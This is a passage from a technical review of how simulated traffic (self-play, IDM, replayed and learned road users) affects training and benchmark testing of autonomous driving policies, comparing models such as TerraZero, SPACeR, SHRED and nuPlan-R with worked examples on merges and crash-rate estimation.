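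Anchors require extra data and computation. HR-PPO needs a small number of recordings and a trained clone. SPACeR needs a large model trained on recordings and must run it on each batch of simulated driving. A run of one billion steps took Chang and colleagues 24 to 48 hours, or 6,000 to 12,000 steps per second. The anchored runs with a small clone reached about 370,000 steps per second. Much of that gap may come from the simulators. Chang and colleagues attribute their slower speed partly to their simulator's lack of support for multiple graphics processors, and they name memory as another limit.

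The SPACeR policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as CAT-K, and simulates 212 scenes per second, compared with 22.5 for SMART. The reference model doesn't have to be good. With a weak one that scored only 0.636 on WOSAC, the self-play policy still reached 0.732, so the policy seems to be loosely guided by the reference more than it copies it.

### Safe, but not where people went

Wu and colleagues compared TerraZero with the anchored policies and with models trained on recordings, using the vehicles in the 2024 edition of WOSAC. The distance in the table is the average distance over time between the simulated and recorded positions in the closest of the 32 runs.

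| Model | Human driving used | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Distance from recording | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Direct imitation | 0.720 | 0.450 | 0.725 | 1.84 m | 17% |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 1.47 m | 6% |
| Plain PPO self-play | Starting positions and goals | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.751 | 12.73 m | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | The same, plus a cloned anchor | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.756 | 12.25 m | 4.4% |
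| SPACeR | The same, plus a CAT-K anchor | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.779 | 4.10 m | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.412 | 0.797 | 6.07 m | 0.6% |

All the figures except TerraZero's come from Chang and colleagues, who retrained the other models. Their SMART is probably weaker than the original, since it used 200 tokens instead of 2,048 and its collision rate of 17% is about three times what other researchers have measured. TerraZero's lead over SMART is therefore doubtful, but it does trail CAT-K. HR-PPO also does worse here than the follow-up project's results would suggest. That project gained 0.045 from the same kind of anchor, but it trained for 20 times as many steps.

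TerraZero's cars collide a tenth as often as CAT-K's and score slightly higher on interaction, but they score lower on motion (0.412 against 0.490) and on map features (0.853 against 0.890). With WOSAC's weights, CAT-K leads by 0.026 overall. Motion adds 0.016 to that lead and map features add 0.013, while interaction reduces it by 0.002.

Even in the best of 32 attempts, TerraZero's cars were on average 6.07 m from where the real cars had been, four times as far as CAT-K's. Plain PPO's cars were 12.73 m away, yet its realism score was within 0.01 of SMART's. This is possible because half of the score depends on collisions and road departures, so a policy can get much of it by driving safely.

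Some of the difference from recorded driving is harmless. TerraZero's cars aren't given the recorded drivers' destinations, so a car may go straight where the person turned, and both choices may be ordinary. Chang and colleagues show a case where the recorded car turned into a car park and SPACeR's car continued along the road. SPACeR's car never left the road, but it got a low score for the map features. Other differences are real faults, such as the hurried driving that plain self-play produces.

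An ego vehicle among such cars would meet competent drivers who rarely make mistakes, but nobody has fitted their mix of turning, speeding up and slowing down to human driving. Such traffic would be more suitable for a first test of driving software than for estimating how often the software will crash.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

The table above covers only vehicles. Self-play does worse on pedestrians and cyclists, for which Wu and colleagues report a combined realism score of 0.688 for TerraZero, 0.729 for SPACeR and 0.668 for HR-PPO.

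*SHRED*, published in October 2026 by several of the same researchers, uses the TerraZero simulator to train all three types together, each with its own motion model and goals. A pedestrian can turn on the spot, stop instantly and move at up to 3 m/s. A cyclist has a steering angle and a wheelbase, and a car has limits on how abruptly it can accelerate. A pedestrian's goal is 10 to 30 m away, across a crosswalk or along the edge of the road, and a cyclist's is 20 to 60 m away along the lanes.

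The rewards also differ by type of road user. Pedestrians get no reward for following lanes, and they are penalized for every moment they spend on the road outside a crosswalk. The weight of that penalty is random, so some pedestrians jaywalk. Cyclists get a small reward for keeping near the edge of the road. Cars get twice the usual collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. All types share one network that processes their surroundings, but each type has its own memory and its own output for choosing actions.

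On the 2024 edition of WOSAC, SHRED scored 0.721 for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, ahead of SPACeR at 0.717 and HR-PPO at 0.690 but behind CAT-K at 0.752. These combined scores are not comparable with the vehicle scores above. SHRED's vehicles scored 0.742, its pedestrians 0.724 and its cyclists 0.672. On the 2025 edition, SHRED scored 0.722, more than 0.06 below the leading models trained on recordings.

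An ablation tested whether each type of road user needs its own way of moving and its own rewards. Giving every type the same way of moving lowered the overall score only from 0.721 to 0.718, and giving every type the same rewards lowered it to 0.714. Doing both lowered it to 0.686. Vehicles lost the most, falling from 0.742 to 0.699, because they kept the car's rewards but moved like pedestrians, which let them turn on the spot. Cyclists barely changed, which suggests that giving them their own way of moving and rewards has so far added little realism.

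The random starting positions and goals mattered about as much as the separate rewards did. Without them the overall score fell to 0.711.

The researchers also raised the number of pedestrians in a scene from 64 to 1,024. As the number grew, more of them walked together and neighbours increasingly headed the same way, although the reward has no term for groups. A comparison crowd of motionless pedestrians facing in random directions showed neither pattern. This is a weak control, because a thousand people walking along the same pavements will often be near someone going their way, even if they all ignore each other.

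It is also hard to tell how realistically SHRED's pedestrians behave. Chang and colleagues point out that WOSAC's measures suit vehicles and do not cover whether people keep to the pavement or use crosswalks. A simulated pedestrian who walks down the middle of an empty road at a normal speed would lose few points, although the ego vehicle would have to brake.

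## What simulated road users do to a policy trained among them

Reinforcement learning gives a driving policy whatever habits earn the most reward in its training traffic. Game theorists call such a policy a *best response*, the strategy that does best against a given set of other players. If $P$ is the mix of behaviour models that control the other road users, training aims for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

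where $\sigma$ is the behaviour model drawn for a scene and the sum is the ego vehicle's discounted reward. A different $P$ can produce a different best policy even if the road, the car and the reward stay the same. The formula gives the policy no credit for coping with drivers outside $P$.

### One merge, several kinds of traffic

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge in front of another car. It can force its way in or wait. Forcing earns 1 if the other driver yields and costs 10 if not, and waiting earns 0. If a share $p$ of drivers yield, forcing earns on average

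$$p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%.

In IDM traffic $p$ is close to 1, because the car behind brakes as hard as the simulator allows. A policy trained there learns to force its way in every time. Where only 70% of drivers yield, that policy loses an average of 2.3 per attempt (a gain of 0.7 minus a loss of 3). Replayed cars never yield to a manoeuvre that the recorded driver did not make, so a policy trained only among them learns to wait. Waiting has no penalty in this example, but in dense traffic it can leave the car stranded at the end of a slip road.

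A policy doesn't learn to watch the other driver in either kind of traffic, because the best action is the same whatever that driver does. Watching helps when drivers differ and the difference shows early enough to act on, for instance because those who will yield ease off the accelerator first. The table gives the average reward per attempt.

| Share of drivers who yield | Always force | Always wait | Force only if the other driver eases off |
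|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 70% | −2.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that every driver who will yield slows down in time and that no other driver does. A policy that has learned to use this cue does well in every row without knowing what share of drivers actually yield. If drivers' intentions were always this easy to read, training traffic would need a variety of drivers but would not need to match human proportions.

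Real signals are less reliable. Suppose three-quarters of yielding drivers slow down, and so do a quarter of those who don't yield. Where 90% of drivers yield, acting on that signal gains an average of 0.675 and loses 0.25 per attempt. Where 70% yield, it gains 0.525 and loses 0.75. A policy trained in the first traffic would therefore have a net loss in the second, even though it checks for the signal before going. With 70% yielding, the signal has to be right more than 81% of the time for acting on it to produce a net gain. So the weaker the signals, the more it matters that simulated drivers yield about as often as real ones.

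### Varied drivers at a T-junction

*Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how training with varied partners affects a policy. The ego vehicle turns left from a side road onto a two-lane road at a T-junction without signals, while social vehicles drive straight along the two-lane road. Every vehicle chooses a speed of 0, 0.5 or 3 m/s.

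The social vehicles get their variety from their rewards. Vehicle $i$ earns

$$R^i = r^i + \beta^i r^0,$$

where $r^i$ rewards its own progress and safety, $r^0$ is the ego vehicle's reward and $\beta^i$ is a preference. A driver with a positive $\beta$ gains when the ego vehicle gets through, so it tends to yield. A driver with a negative $\beta$ gains by blocking it.

Training took four stages:

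1. A first ego policy learned among IDM cars, so that the social vehicles would have a sensible partner to practise with.
2. Five guiding policies learned to drive the social vehicles, one for each whole-number preference from −1 to 3.
3. A single network learned to drive with any preference in that range. Whenever the preference was within 0.1 of one of the five, which happened about a fifth of the time, a penalty kept the network close to the corresponding guiding policy.
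4. The final ego policy learned in scenes where IDM or the new network controlled the social vehicles, with equal probability.

The ego policy never observes $\beta$. A separate network, trained beforehand to reconstruct vehicles' recent movements, summarises how each one has been driving, and the policy uses that summary to decide whether to go. In the merge example, this would let the policy consider how the other vehicles have been driving before it merges.

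Lee and colleagues compared this policy with two earlier ones that had trained only among IDM cars. The better of the two handled IDM traffic well but often collided with the learned drivers. The new policy handled both kinds well. It also did better than both earlier policies among drivers it had not trained with, some produced by a different learning algorithm and others with preferences ranging down to −3. In one of these scenes, the older policy tried to pass through a narrow gap between social vehicles and crashed. The new one let the aggressive drivers pass and turned when both approaching drivers were considerate.

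Variety alone was not enough, because without the guiding policies the social vehicles did not behave according to their preferences, and in particular did not become properly aggressive. An ego policy trained among them coped with those vehicles but did poorly among unseen ones. This fits the merge example, in which watching other drivers is useful only if their early behaviour indicates what they will do next.

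The test covers only one junction at no more than about 11 km/h, and the unseen drivers had rewards of the same form as the training drivers. The most hostile unseen drivers were also not much like people. If a crash lowers each party's reward by $c$, a driver with $\beta = -3$ receives $-c + 3c = 2c$, so it gains from a collision. The result is good evidence that a policy trained only in IDM traffic overfits to it, but much weaker evidence about how either policy would do among human drivers.

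### Partners with some human habits

A larger test in June 2026 used recorded human drivers as the unfamiliar traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares plain self-play with self-play anchored to a policy cloned from a small amount of human driving. Each policy drove one car per scene in 10,000 unseen scenes, while all other road users replayed their recorded motion. The researchers counted only the collisions that the policy's car caused, because a replayed car can also hit it from behind.

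| Training method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions among replayed drivers | All collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation (SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning) | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

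Anchoring the self-play policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Differences among the three largest anchors are within the margin of error. The remaining crashes were also milder. A vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h) in 23.3% of the plain self-play policy's collisions, compared with 2.0% of the anchored policy's. Above that level, the risk of serious injury rises substantially. In the researchers' videos, the plain policy drives through narrow gaps where the anchored one waits for others to pass.

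The merge example predicts this behaviour for a policy whose partners always make room. But the experiment can't show that better partners caused the improvement, because the anchor applies to every car in training and so makes the learner, as well as its partners, drive more like a human.

Another comparison in the same paper varies only the traffic. Some policies trained by reinforcement learning among replayed drivers, with no copies of themselves on the road. Among replayed drivers, they caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than any in the table. Among copies of themselves, their collision rate was 0.8–1.2%, several times that of the policies anchored to at least 30 minutes of driving. Each method did best in the kind of traffic it had trained in. Because replayed drivers cannot react, doing well among them does not establish that a policy would do well among people.

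All the policies performed worse in close interactions. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases. Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable, because replayed cars cut in abruptly and left no room to respond.

### High scores without human-like partners

Several of the best driving policies of 2025 and 2026 trained among simulated road users not fitted to human behaviour. The usual benchmark is nuPlan's val14, which has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, drawn from 14 common driving situations. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules. In the reactive version, IDM controls the surrounding vehicles, while pedestrians and other road users follow their recorded paths.

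Wu and colleagues report 94.19 for TerraZero and 93.8 for Gigaflow. *DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports 94.25 for DriveRL, the part of its system that learns to drive from positions and a map. The four policies below trained in quite different traffic.

| Policy | Other road users in training | Reactive val14 score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveRL | IDM cars in half of the scenes, replayed cars in the other half | 94.25 |
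| TerraZero | Copies of itself, IDM cars, cars with a rule-based planner, scripted pedestrians | 94.19 |
| DriveRL with self-play | Up to ten copies of itself, plus IDM or replayed cars | 93.92 |
| Gigaflow | Copies of itself with random reward weights | 93.8 |

All four beat the best purely imitative planner in Wu and colleagues' comparison, which scored 85.37. The differences between the four mean little, because papers report different scores for the same planner. Wu and colleagues list CaRL, another reinforcement-learning planner, at 90.60, while *DriveZero* lists it at 93.12. That discrepancy is more than five times the gap between the top and bottom rows.

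Familiarity with IDM can't be the main reason for these val14 scores. TerraZero and DriveRL both trained against IDM cars, and val14's traffic is also IDM, so they were tested partly on a kind of driver they had trained with. But Gigaflow scored within half a point of them, even though every moving vehicle in its training was a copy of the policy, according to Wu and colleagues.

The more serious problem is that IDM traffic corresponds to the top row of the merge table, where a policy that always forces its way in and one that looks first do equally well, so a benchmark built from such drivers cannot separate them. The score does, however, include time to collision, which discourages the most reckless merges, and TerraZero had the best time-to-collision figure in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Excessive caution is harder to catch, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can game val14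 by being more cautious than any human driver would be.

DriveZero's developers give the same explanation for a puzzling result. They expected self-play to help because its cars respond to the ego vehicle more naturally than IDM or replayed cars do, but the best self-play version averaged 93.11 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 93.01 for the version without self-play. They attribute the small difference to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which does not reward natural interaction. That is plausible but not established, since the self-play version also trained with a quarter as many parallel scenes and twice as many updates. The other three self-play versions scored between 92.24 and 92.40, so the details of the training mattered more than whether the other cars were copies of the policy.

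Val14 also leaves out things that matter to other drivers. For example, running a red light does not lower the score. In a smaller DriveZero training set-up, adding a penalty for it cut the policy's rate of red-light violations, in scenes where the human had complied, from 3.88% to 2.03%. The safer policy scored 1.84 points lower on reactive val14, a drop four times the gap between DriveRL and Gigaflow.

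### Rare situations and real images

InterPlan is a harder test that alters nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. TerraZero scored 70.87 on InterPlan's 80 official scenes, ahead of a rule-based planner at 63.66, and 71.31 on a larger set of 335. These scenes require the policy to deal with other vehicles in its way, so they are more relevant to the dispute than val14 is.

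The result supports training with variety, but it does not separate the effect of varied drivers from that of varied scenery. Wu and colleagues attribute the score to TerraZero's training scenes, which contain traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers and so resemble InterPlan. For each benchmark, they also adjusted the reward weights that the policy receives as input, without retraining it. On the larger set, the policy avoided at-fault collisions 95.5% of the time, but it was often slow or stuck, scoring only 67.1 for progress along the route. Its simulated partners could have taught it to be too wary, but blocked lanes would produce the same pattern.

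OpenGigaflow, released in 2026, slightly strengthens the case for training without human data. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report that agents trained entirely on synthetic data, on maps from the CARLA simulator, match Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveZero on planning benchmarks. They also report that training takes one GPU, compared with eight for Gigaflow. Because the code and trained agents are public, other researchers can test the policy in traffic that its developers did not choose, which they could not do with Gigaflow.

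Policies trained in simplified traffic can also drive from realistic camera images. Rowe and colleagues trained a policy by self-play in a world of plain boxes, then adapted only the part that processes images. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs real streets as photorealistic scenes, it scored 38.5, compared with 38.1 for the best planner that learned from human trajectories. But in the most extreme scenes it scored 21.6, while a similar planner trained on human driving scored 32.5. DriveZero's camera-based system later reached 46.6 overall after training on extra simulated scenes. These results mainly test perception, and a policy could score well while still misjudging whether another driver will yield.

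### Do the partners have to be human-like?

The benchmark results of Gigaflow and OpenGigaflow show that a policy can learn ordinary driving even if its training traffic doesn't resemble people. Ordinary driving consists mostly of keeping to a lane, following other cars and not hitting anything, and a policy can learn those skills among almost any competent drivers.

These results provide much less evidence about negotiation. Supporters of pure self-play can argue that a wide enough range of simulated drivers will include something close to any human, so a policy that adapts to each driver will adapt to people too. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this on a small scale. The opposing argument is that people rely on shared conventions and on faint signals whose meaning depends on how people usually behave. Random reward weights produce cautious and aggressive drivers, but won't necessarily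 produce drivers who slow slightly to offer a gap. The drop in at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% suggests that plain self-play was missing something, and that half an hour of recordings supplied much of it.

That comparison is also limited because the plain self-play policy was deliberately rewarded only for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, and its cars drove much too fast. Gigaflow and TerraZero have richer rewards and more varied partners, which may already supply some of what the human anchor added. To measure how much human data adds when partners are already varied, researchers would have to test an anchored policy and a policy like TerraZero against the same replayed drivers, and then against the same reactive ones.

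### Evidence from real roads

Measurements on public roads could settle the question, but there are hardly any. DriveZero tested DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles in dense traffic on an urban road. The training for this version used in-house recordings only for the starting scenes and goals. DriveZero chose self-play for driving among people, although it had brought no consistent gain on nuPlan.

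Their choice shows what experienced developers expect, and the drive shows that such a policy can operate on a real street. They published a video but did not report the distance driven, number of interventions or collision rate. They also did not report driving the version without self-play on the same roads, so we cannot tell from the drive what the training partners contributed. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* also does not establish whether good results among replayed and IDM cars carry over to the road.

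A useful road comparison would not need an enormous fleet. Suppose a safety driver takes over once every 100 km with one policy and once every 200 km with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 70 takeovers in total, or roughly 4,500 km with each policy. Comparing crash rates would take far more driving, because crashes are much rarer than takeovers.

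## What simulated road users do to test results

Developers use simulated tests to estimate how often their driving software would crash on real roads and to rank different versions of it. Simulated road users can distort both results by driving unlike people, or by never doing the rare things that cause most crashes.

### A cut-in once in a thousand encounters

Suppose the ego vehicle encounters other cars a million times on real roads. In 1 encounter in 1,000, the other driver cuts into the ego vehicle's lane with too little room, and the policy crashes in 2% of these cut-ins. The other encounters cause one crash in total. The policy would therefore crash 1,000 × 0.02 + 1 = 21 times.

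In a simulator whose drivers never cut in, the driving system being tested crashes once, which is 1/21 of the true number. In a simulator whose drivers cut in 5% of the time, it faces 50,000 cut-ins and crashes about 1,000 times, nearly 50 times the true number. These errors occur even if every simulated driver moves exactly as a person would.

A tester can correct the higher figure by *importance sampling*, which weights each simulated encounter $x_i$ by the ratio of its real probability $p$ to its simulated probability $q$:

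$$\hat N = \sum_i \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the encounter ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Each cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.05, or 1/50, so the 1,000 crashes count as 20. Each ordinary encounter gets a weight of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05, and the total is again 21. The exaggeration also makes the estimate more precise, because by chance alone a count of 20 crashes typically varies by about 22% from one test to the next, and a count of 1,000 by about 3%.

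Weighting can't correct results from the simulator whose drivers never cut in, because there are no cut-ins to weight. With the other simulator, the tester has to know how often real drivers cut in. If they cut in once in 500 encounters, the policy would crash 41 times, but a tester who assumed once in 1,000 would report 21 crashes. Estimating the frequency to within about 10% takes roughly 100 recorded cut-ins, or 100,000 recorded encounters if cut-ins happen once in 1,000. An event that happens once in a million encounters would take 100 million recorded encounters.

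The simulated cut-ins also have to be as difficult as real ones. If simulated drivers leave slightly more room than people do, and the policy crashes in 0.5% of their cut-ins instead of 2%, the total is 6 even with the correct weights.

Rankings can be wrong in the same ways. The table also includes two hypothetical versions of the software that handle cut-ins better than the original, version A, but make more mistakes in ordinary traffic.

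| Version | Crash rate in cut-ins | Crashes in ordinary encounters | Total on real roads | Total if nobody cuts in | Unweighted total if 5% cut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1,001 |
| B | 1% | 5 | 15 | 5 | 505 |
| C | 1.5% | 10 | 25 | 10 | 760 |

On real roads, B is the safest and C the most dangerous. In simulation, A looks safest if there are no cut-ins, and C looks safer than A if there are too many.

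Official guidance covers both the variety of events and their frequency. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), from the French transport ministry, recommends that test catalogues include reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour, such as wrong-way driving or a sudden crossing. It does not require the software to avoid every resulting collision. ISO 34505 (2025), the international standard for turning driving scenarios into test cases, includes frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria.

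### The same planners in replayed and IDM traffic

Evidence of how much simulated traffic affects scores comes mostly from nuPlan, which can run the same scenes with different road users. Its developers provided log replay and IDM traffic. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), they explain that they did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

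In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested five planners and the recorded human path on val14, once in replayed traffic and once in IDM traffic.

| Driver | Method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | – | 93.5 | 80.3 | −13.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | −0.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.6 | 89.7 | −2.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
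| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | −6.9 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | −8.5 |

The human path's score fell the most. Its progress score stayed at 99.0, while its collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6. The person had driven safely among the real cars, but IDM moved those cars differently and the recorded path could not adjust, so it ran into them. Four of the five planners outscored the human path in IDM traffic, but that is weak evidence about how well people drive.

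Jaeger and colleagues attribute the imitation planners' losses to their training, which used unreactive traffic. These planners lost points mostly on progress. PlanTF's progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2, while its collision score rose from 94.2 to 95.2. Diffusion Planner's progress score fell from 94.2 to 85.9, and its collision score fell by 2.8 points. So the imitation planners were more often slow or stuck among IDM cars, and only Diffusion Planner also crashed noticeably more.

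The choice of traffic changed the gap between planners more than their order. PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner by 3.2 points in replayed traffic and by 9.4 in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed generates its candidate paths with IDM, simulates each one and picks the best, so in IDM traffic the surrounding cars follow the same formula it uses.

### nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with learned ones controlled by a diffusion model. That model is built on the same design as Nexus, which AutoWorld outperformed.

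This diffusion model gives each car a separate noise level for each moment in the scene, whereas an ordinary one applies the same level to the whole scene at each stage. The recent past and the car's goal have little noise, and the future has more. If the ego vehicle does something unexpected, the simulator can write its new position into the scene as nearly noise-free data, and the model adapts the other cars' future movements to it. The planner and the model-controlled cars both update ten times a second.

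Only some cars react. The simulator gives each car $i$ an interaction score:

$$\mathcal I_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_{\text{thresh}}} + w_v\,\frac{|v_{i,\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,(1-|\cos\Delta\theta_i|)$$

The score is higher for cars that are close to the ego vehicle (small distance $d_i$), moving fast relative to it ($v_{i,\text{rel}}$), or pointing across its path ($\Delta\theta_i$ is the difference in heading). The weights $w$ balance the three terms, and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ sets how quickly the distance term shrinks as cars get farther away. The learned model drives the cars with the highest scores, and the rest follow their recordings, which saves computation and keeps most of the traffic close to what happened. However, the heading term is zero for an oncoming car, which points in exactly the opposite direction, until the ego vehicle starts to turn left across its path.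 The car's high relative speed partly compensates.

Peng and colleagues tested eight planners and the recorded human path on two sets of scenes, one random and one chosen for difficulty. Scores are out of 100.

| Driver | Method | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | – | 68.80 | 85.85 | 75.86 | 94.25 |
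| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus learning | 76.07 | 67.44 | 91.29 | 90.48 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | 91.64 | 90.62 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | 72.42 | 70.75 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68.83 | 75.70 | 83.21 | 88.46 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 60.34 | 73.41 | 78.86 | 84.98 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 49.06 | 55.71 | 60.92 | 66.19 |
| RasterModel | Imitation | 52.44 | 51.12 | 68.64 | 66.28 |
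| GC-PGP | Imitation | 42.80 | 46.13 | 56.46 | 59.79 |

On the hard scenes, changing the program that drove the other cars reversed the order of the top planners. PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner by 6.4 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 8.4 in the learned traffic. PlanTF, which had scored below a plain IDM car, outscored both PDM planners in the learned traffic.

On the random scenes, PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2 but did not reverse. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners do better in realistic traffic, but RasterModel, which is also learned, scored slightly lower in the new traffic on both sets of scenes.

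They also added two measures. *Success rate* is the share of scenes in which the planner scores above zero, meaning it avoided major failures such as a serious collision. *All-core pass rate* is the share in which it scores above 0.5 on every core component, such as safety, comfort and efficiency. On the hard scenes with learned traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed succeeded in 80.88% and PlanTF in 79.41%, a difference of about four scenes. But PDM-Closed passed on every core component in only 46.69%, compared with 67.28% for PlanTF.

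### Whether the learned traffic is right

The reversal shows that the choice of simulated traffic affects test results, but not that the new traffic is more realistic. Peng and colleagues tested realism separately, in 8-second simulations where Diffusion Planner drove the ego vehicle.

| Traffic | Mismatch in time to collision | Variety of paths | Cars leaving the road | Collisions with the ego vehicle |
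|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.988 | 4.36% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 0.841 | 0.0% | 2.33% |
| Nexus | 1.80 | 0.975 | 5.53% | 1.75% |
| nuPlan-R | 1.49 | 0.987 | 4.79% | 1.45% |

The first measure compares how much time the simulated and recorded cars had left before a collision, with 0 meaning a perfect match. IDM cars had more time left than the recorded cars. The variety measure is the entropy of the cars' paths, and nuPlan-R nearly matches the recordings on it. In Peng and colleagues' example scenes, cars controlled by a learned model adjust their turning path to get round the ego vehicle, while IDM cars stay on the centre line and overlap with the ego vehicle.

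But the cars that nuPlan-R leaves on their recorded paths match the recordings automatically, which improves its figures for variety and probably for time to collision. The collision column is also a weak test of reactivity. Replayed cars, which cannot react, hit the ego vehicle in only 1.53% of cases, so the planner must have stayed close to the recorded path. In ReactSim-Bench, where the ego vehicle takes new paths, replayed cars hit it in 83% of scenes.

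The same doubt applies to the human path, whose score on the hard scenes rose from 68.80 in IDM traffic to 85.85 in the learned traffic. A path that was safe among the real cars should also be safe among learned cars that drive like them, so the rise is evidence for nuPlan-R. But the score would also rise if the learned cars simply stayed near their recordings. Such traffic favours any planner that drives as the recorded person did, which planners trained by imitation are designed to do.

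Jaeger and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible. On val14, replacing IDM traffic with replay raised Diffusion Planner's score by 6.9 points and PlanTF's by 8.5. On the random scenes, replacing it with nuPlan-R's learned cars raised their scores by 5.3 and 6.1 points. The scenes differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the learned cars helped these two planners about as much as unreactive replay did.

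Replay cannot explain why PDM-Closed lost 7.9 points on the hard scenes, since on val14 it scored slightly better among replayed cars than among IDM cars. Cars driven by learned models may swerve or cut in, which a planner that expects lane-keeping would handle badly. They may also fail to make room when PDM-Closed leaves the recorded path. In that case, flaws in the simulated traffic would account for some of the lost points, though the effect is limited because nuPlan penalises only collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault.

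When a separate planner drove the ego vehicle, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that Nexus cars collided with it at a rate of 35–38%. Nexus cars also collided with each other at a rate of 22% with a rule-based planner and 27% with a learned one, against 9% and 11% for AutoWorld. Peng and colleagues measured Nexus's collisions with the ego vehicle at only 1.75%. Their version drives fewer cars and smooths their paths, so it may behave much better. Even allowing for different definitions, a gap that wide suggests that a traffic model's quality depends heavily on what drives the ego vehicle and in which scenes.

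A third explanation for the changed scores is the metrics. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of nuPlan's scoring rules measure similarity to the recorded driver, which penalises planners that do not imitate people. This bias exists even with plain IDM cars, and a developer can remove it without changing the simulator. These rules distort results more as traffic departs further from the recording, because following the recorded driver then makes less sense. For example, a planner would lose points on a rule that compares its progress with the recorded driver's if it waited for a simulated car that the driver never met.

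The same paper summarises another 2025 experiment, in which Hagedorn and colleagues also replaced IDM with a learned model. They found that IDM traffic overestimates planners' performance. With the learned model, scores fell by different amounts and some planners changed places in the ranking. In nuPlan-R, by contrast, five entries scored higher and four scored lower on the hard scenes. Rankings shifted in both experiments, but the results conflict on whether realistic traffic makes the test harder, which is a reason not to treat either learned model as correct.

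Testing planners in several kinds of simulated traffic at least shows whether their ranking depends on which kind is used. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses log replay, IDM and cars controlled by a version of SMART. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) keeps the same hard scenes and changes only how the other road users behave. In one version they all follow a learned model of normal driving, and in the other up to two at a time become adversaries. A planner scores zero on any scene it fails to complete, so it cannot raise its average by failing difficult scenes.

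### Whose fault a simulated crash is

A crash count can also mislead if the test blames the software for collisions that the traffic caused. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt recorded streets so that planners working from camera and lidar data could drive through them. In its tests, replayed traffic raised the total number of collisions but led to an undercount of those the ego vehicle caused, possibly because a replayed car can hit the ego vehicle from behind and end the run before the planner makes a mistake.

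AETHER's cars follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks them. IDM then makes them brake, and they return to their recorded timetable once the way is clear. The ego vehicle counts as at fault in any collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

AETHER also makes pedestrians react, which nuPlan does not. A pedestrian near the kerb steps into the road within a time $\Delta t$ with probability

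$$1 - e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the gap to the nearest threatening vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a crosswalk, the distance to the kerb and the walking speed. At $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, a pedestrian has a 39% chance of stepping out in the next second. If a slower approach by the ego vehicle doubles $\lambda$, the chance rises to 63%. Li and colleagues fitted most of these effects to recorded road entries. Drivers yielded too rarely in the recordings to estimate that effect, so they set it by assumption. For testing a car at a crosswalk, it is probably the most important one, because it determines what happens when the software stops for somebody.

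### The ISO standard for virtual test environments

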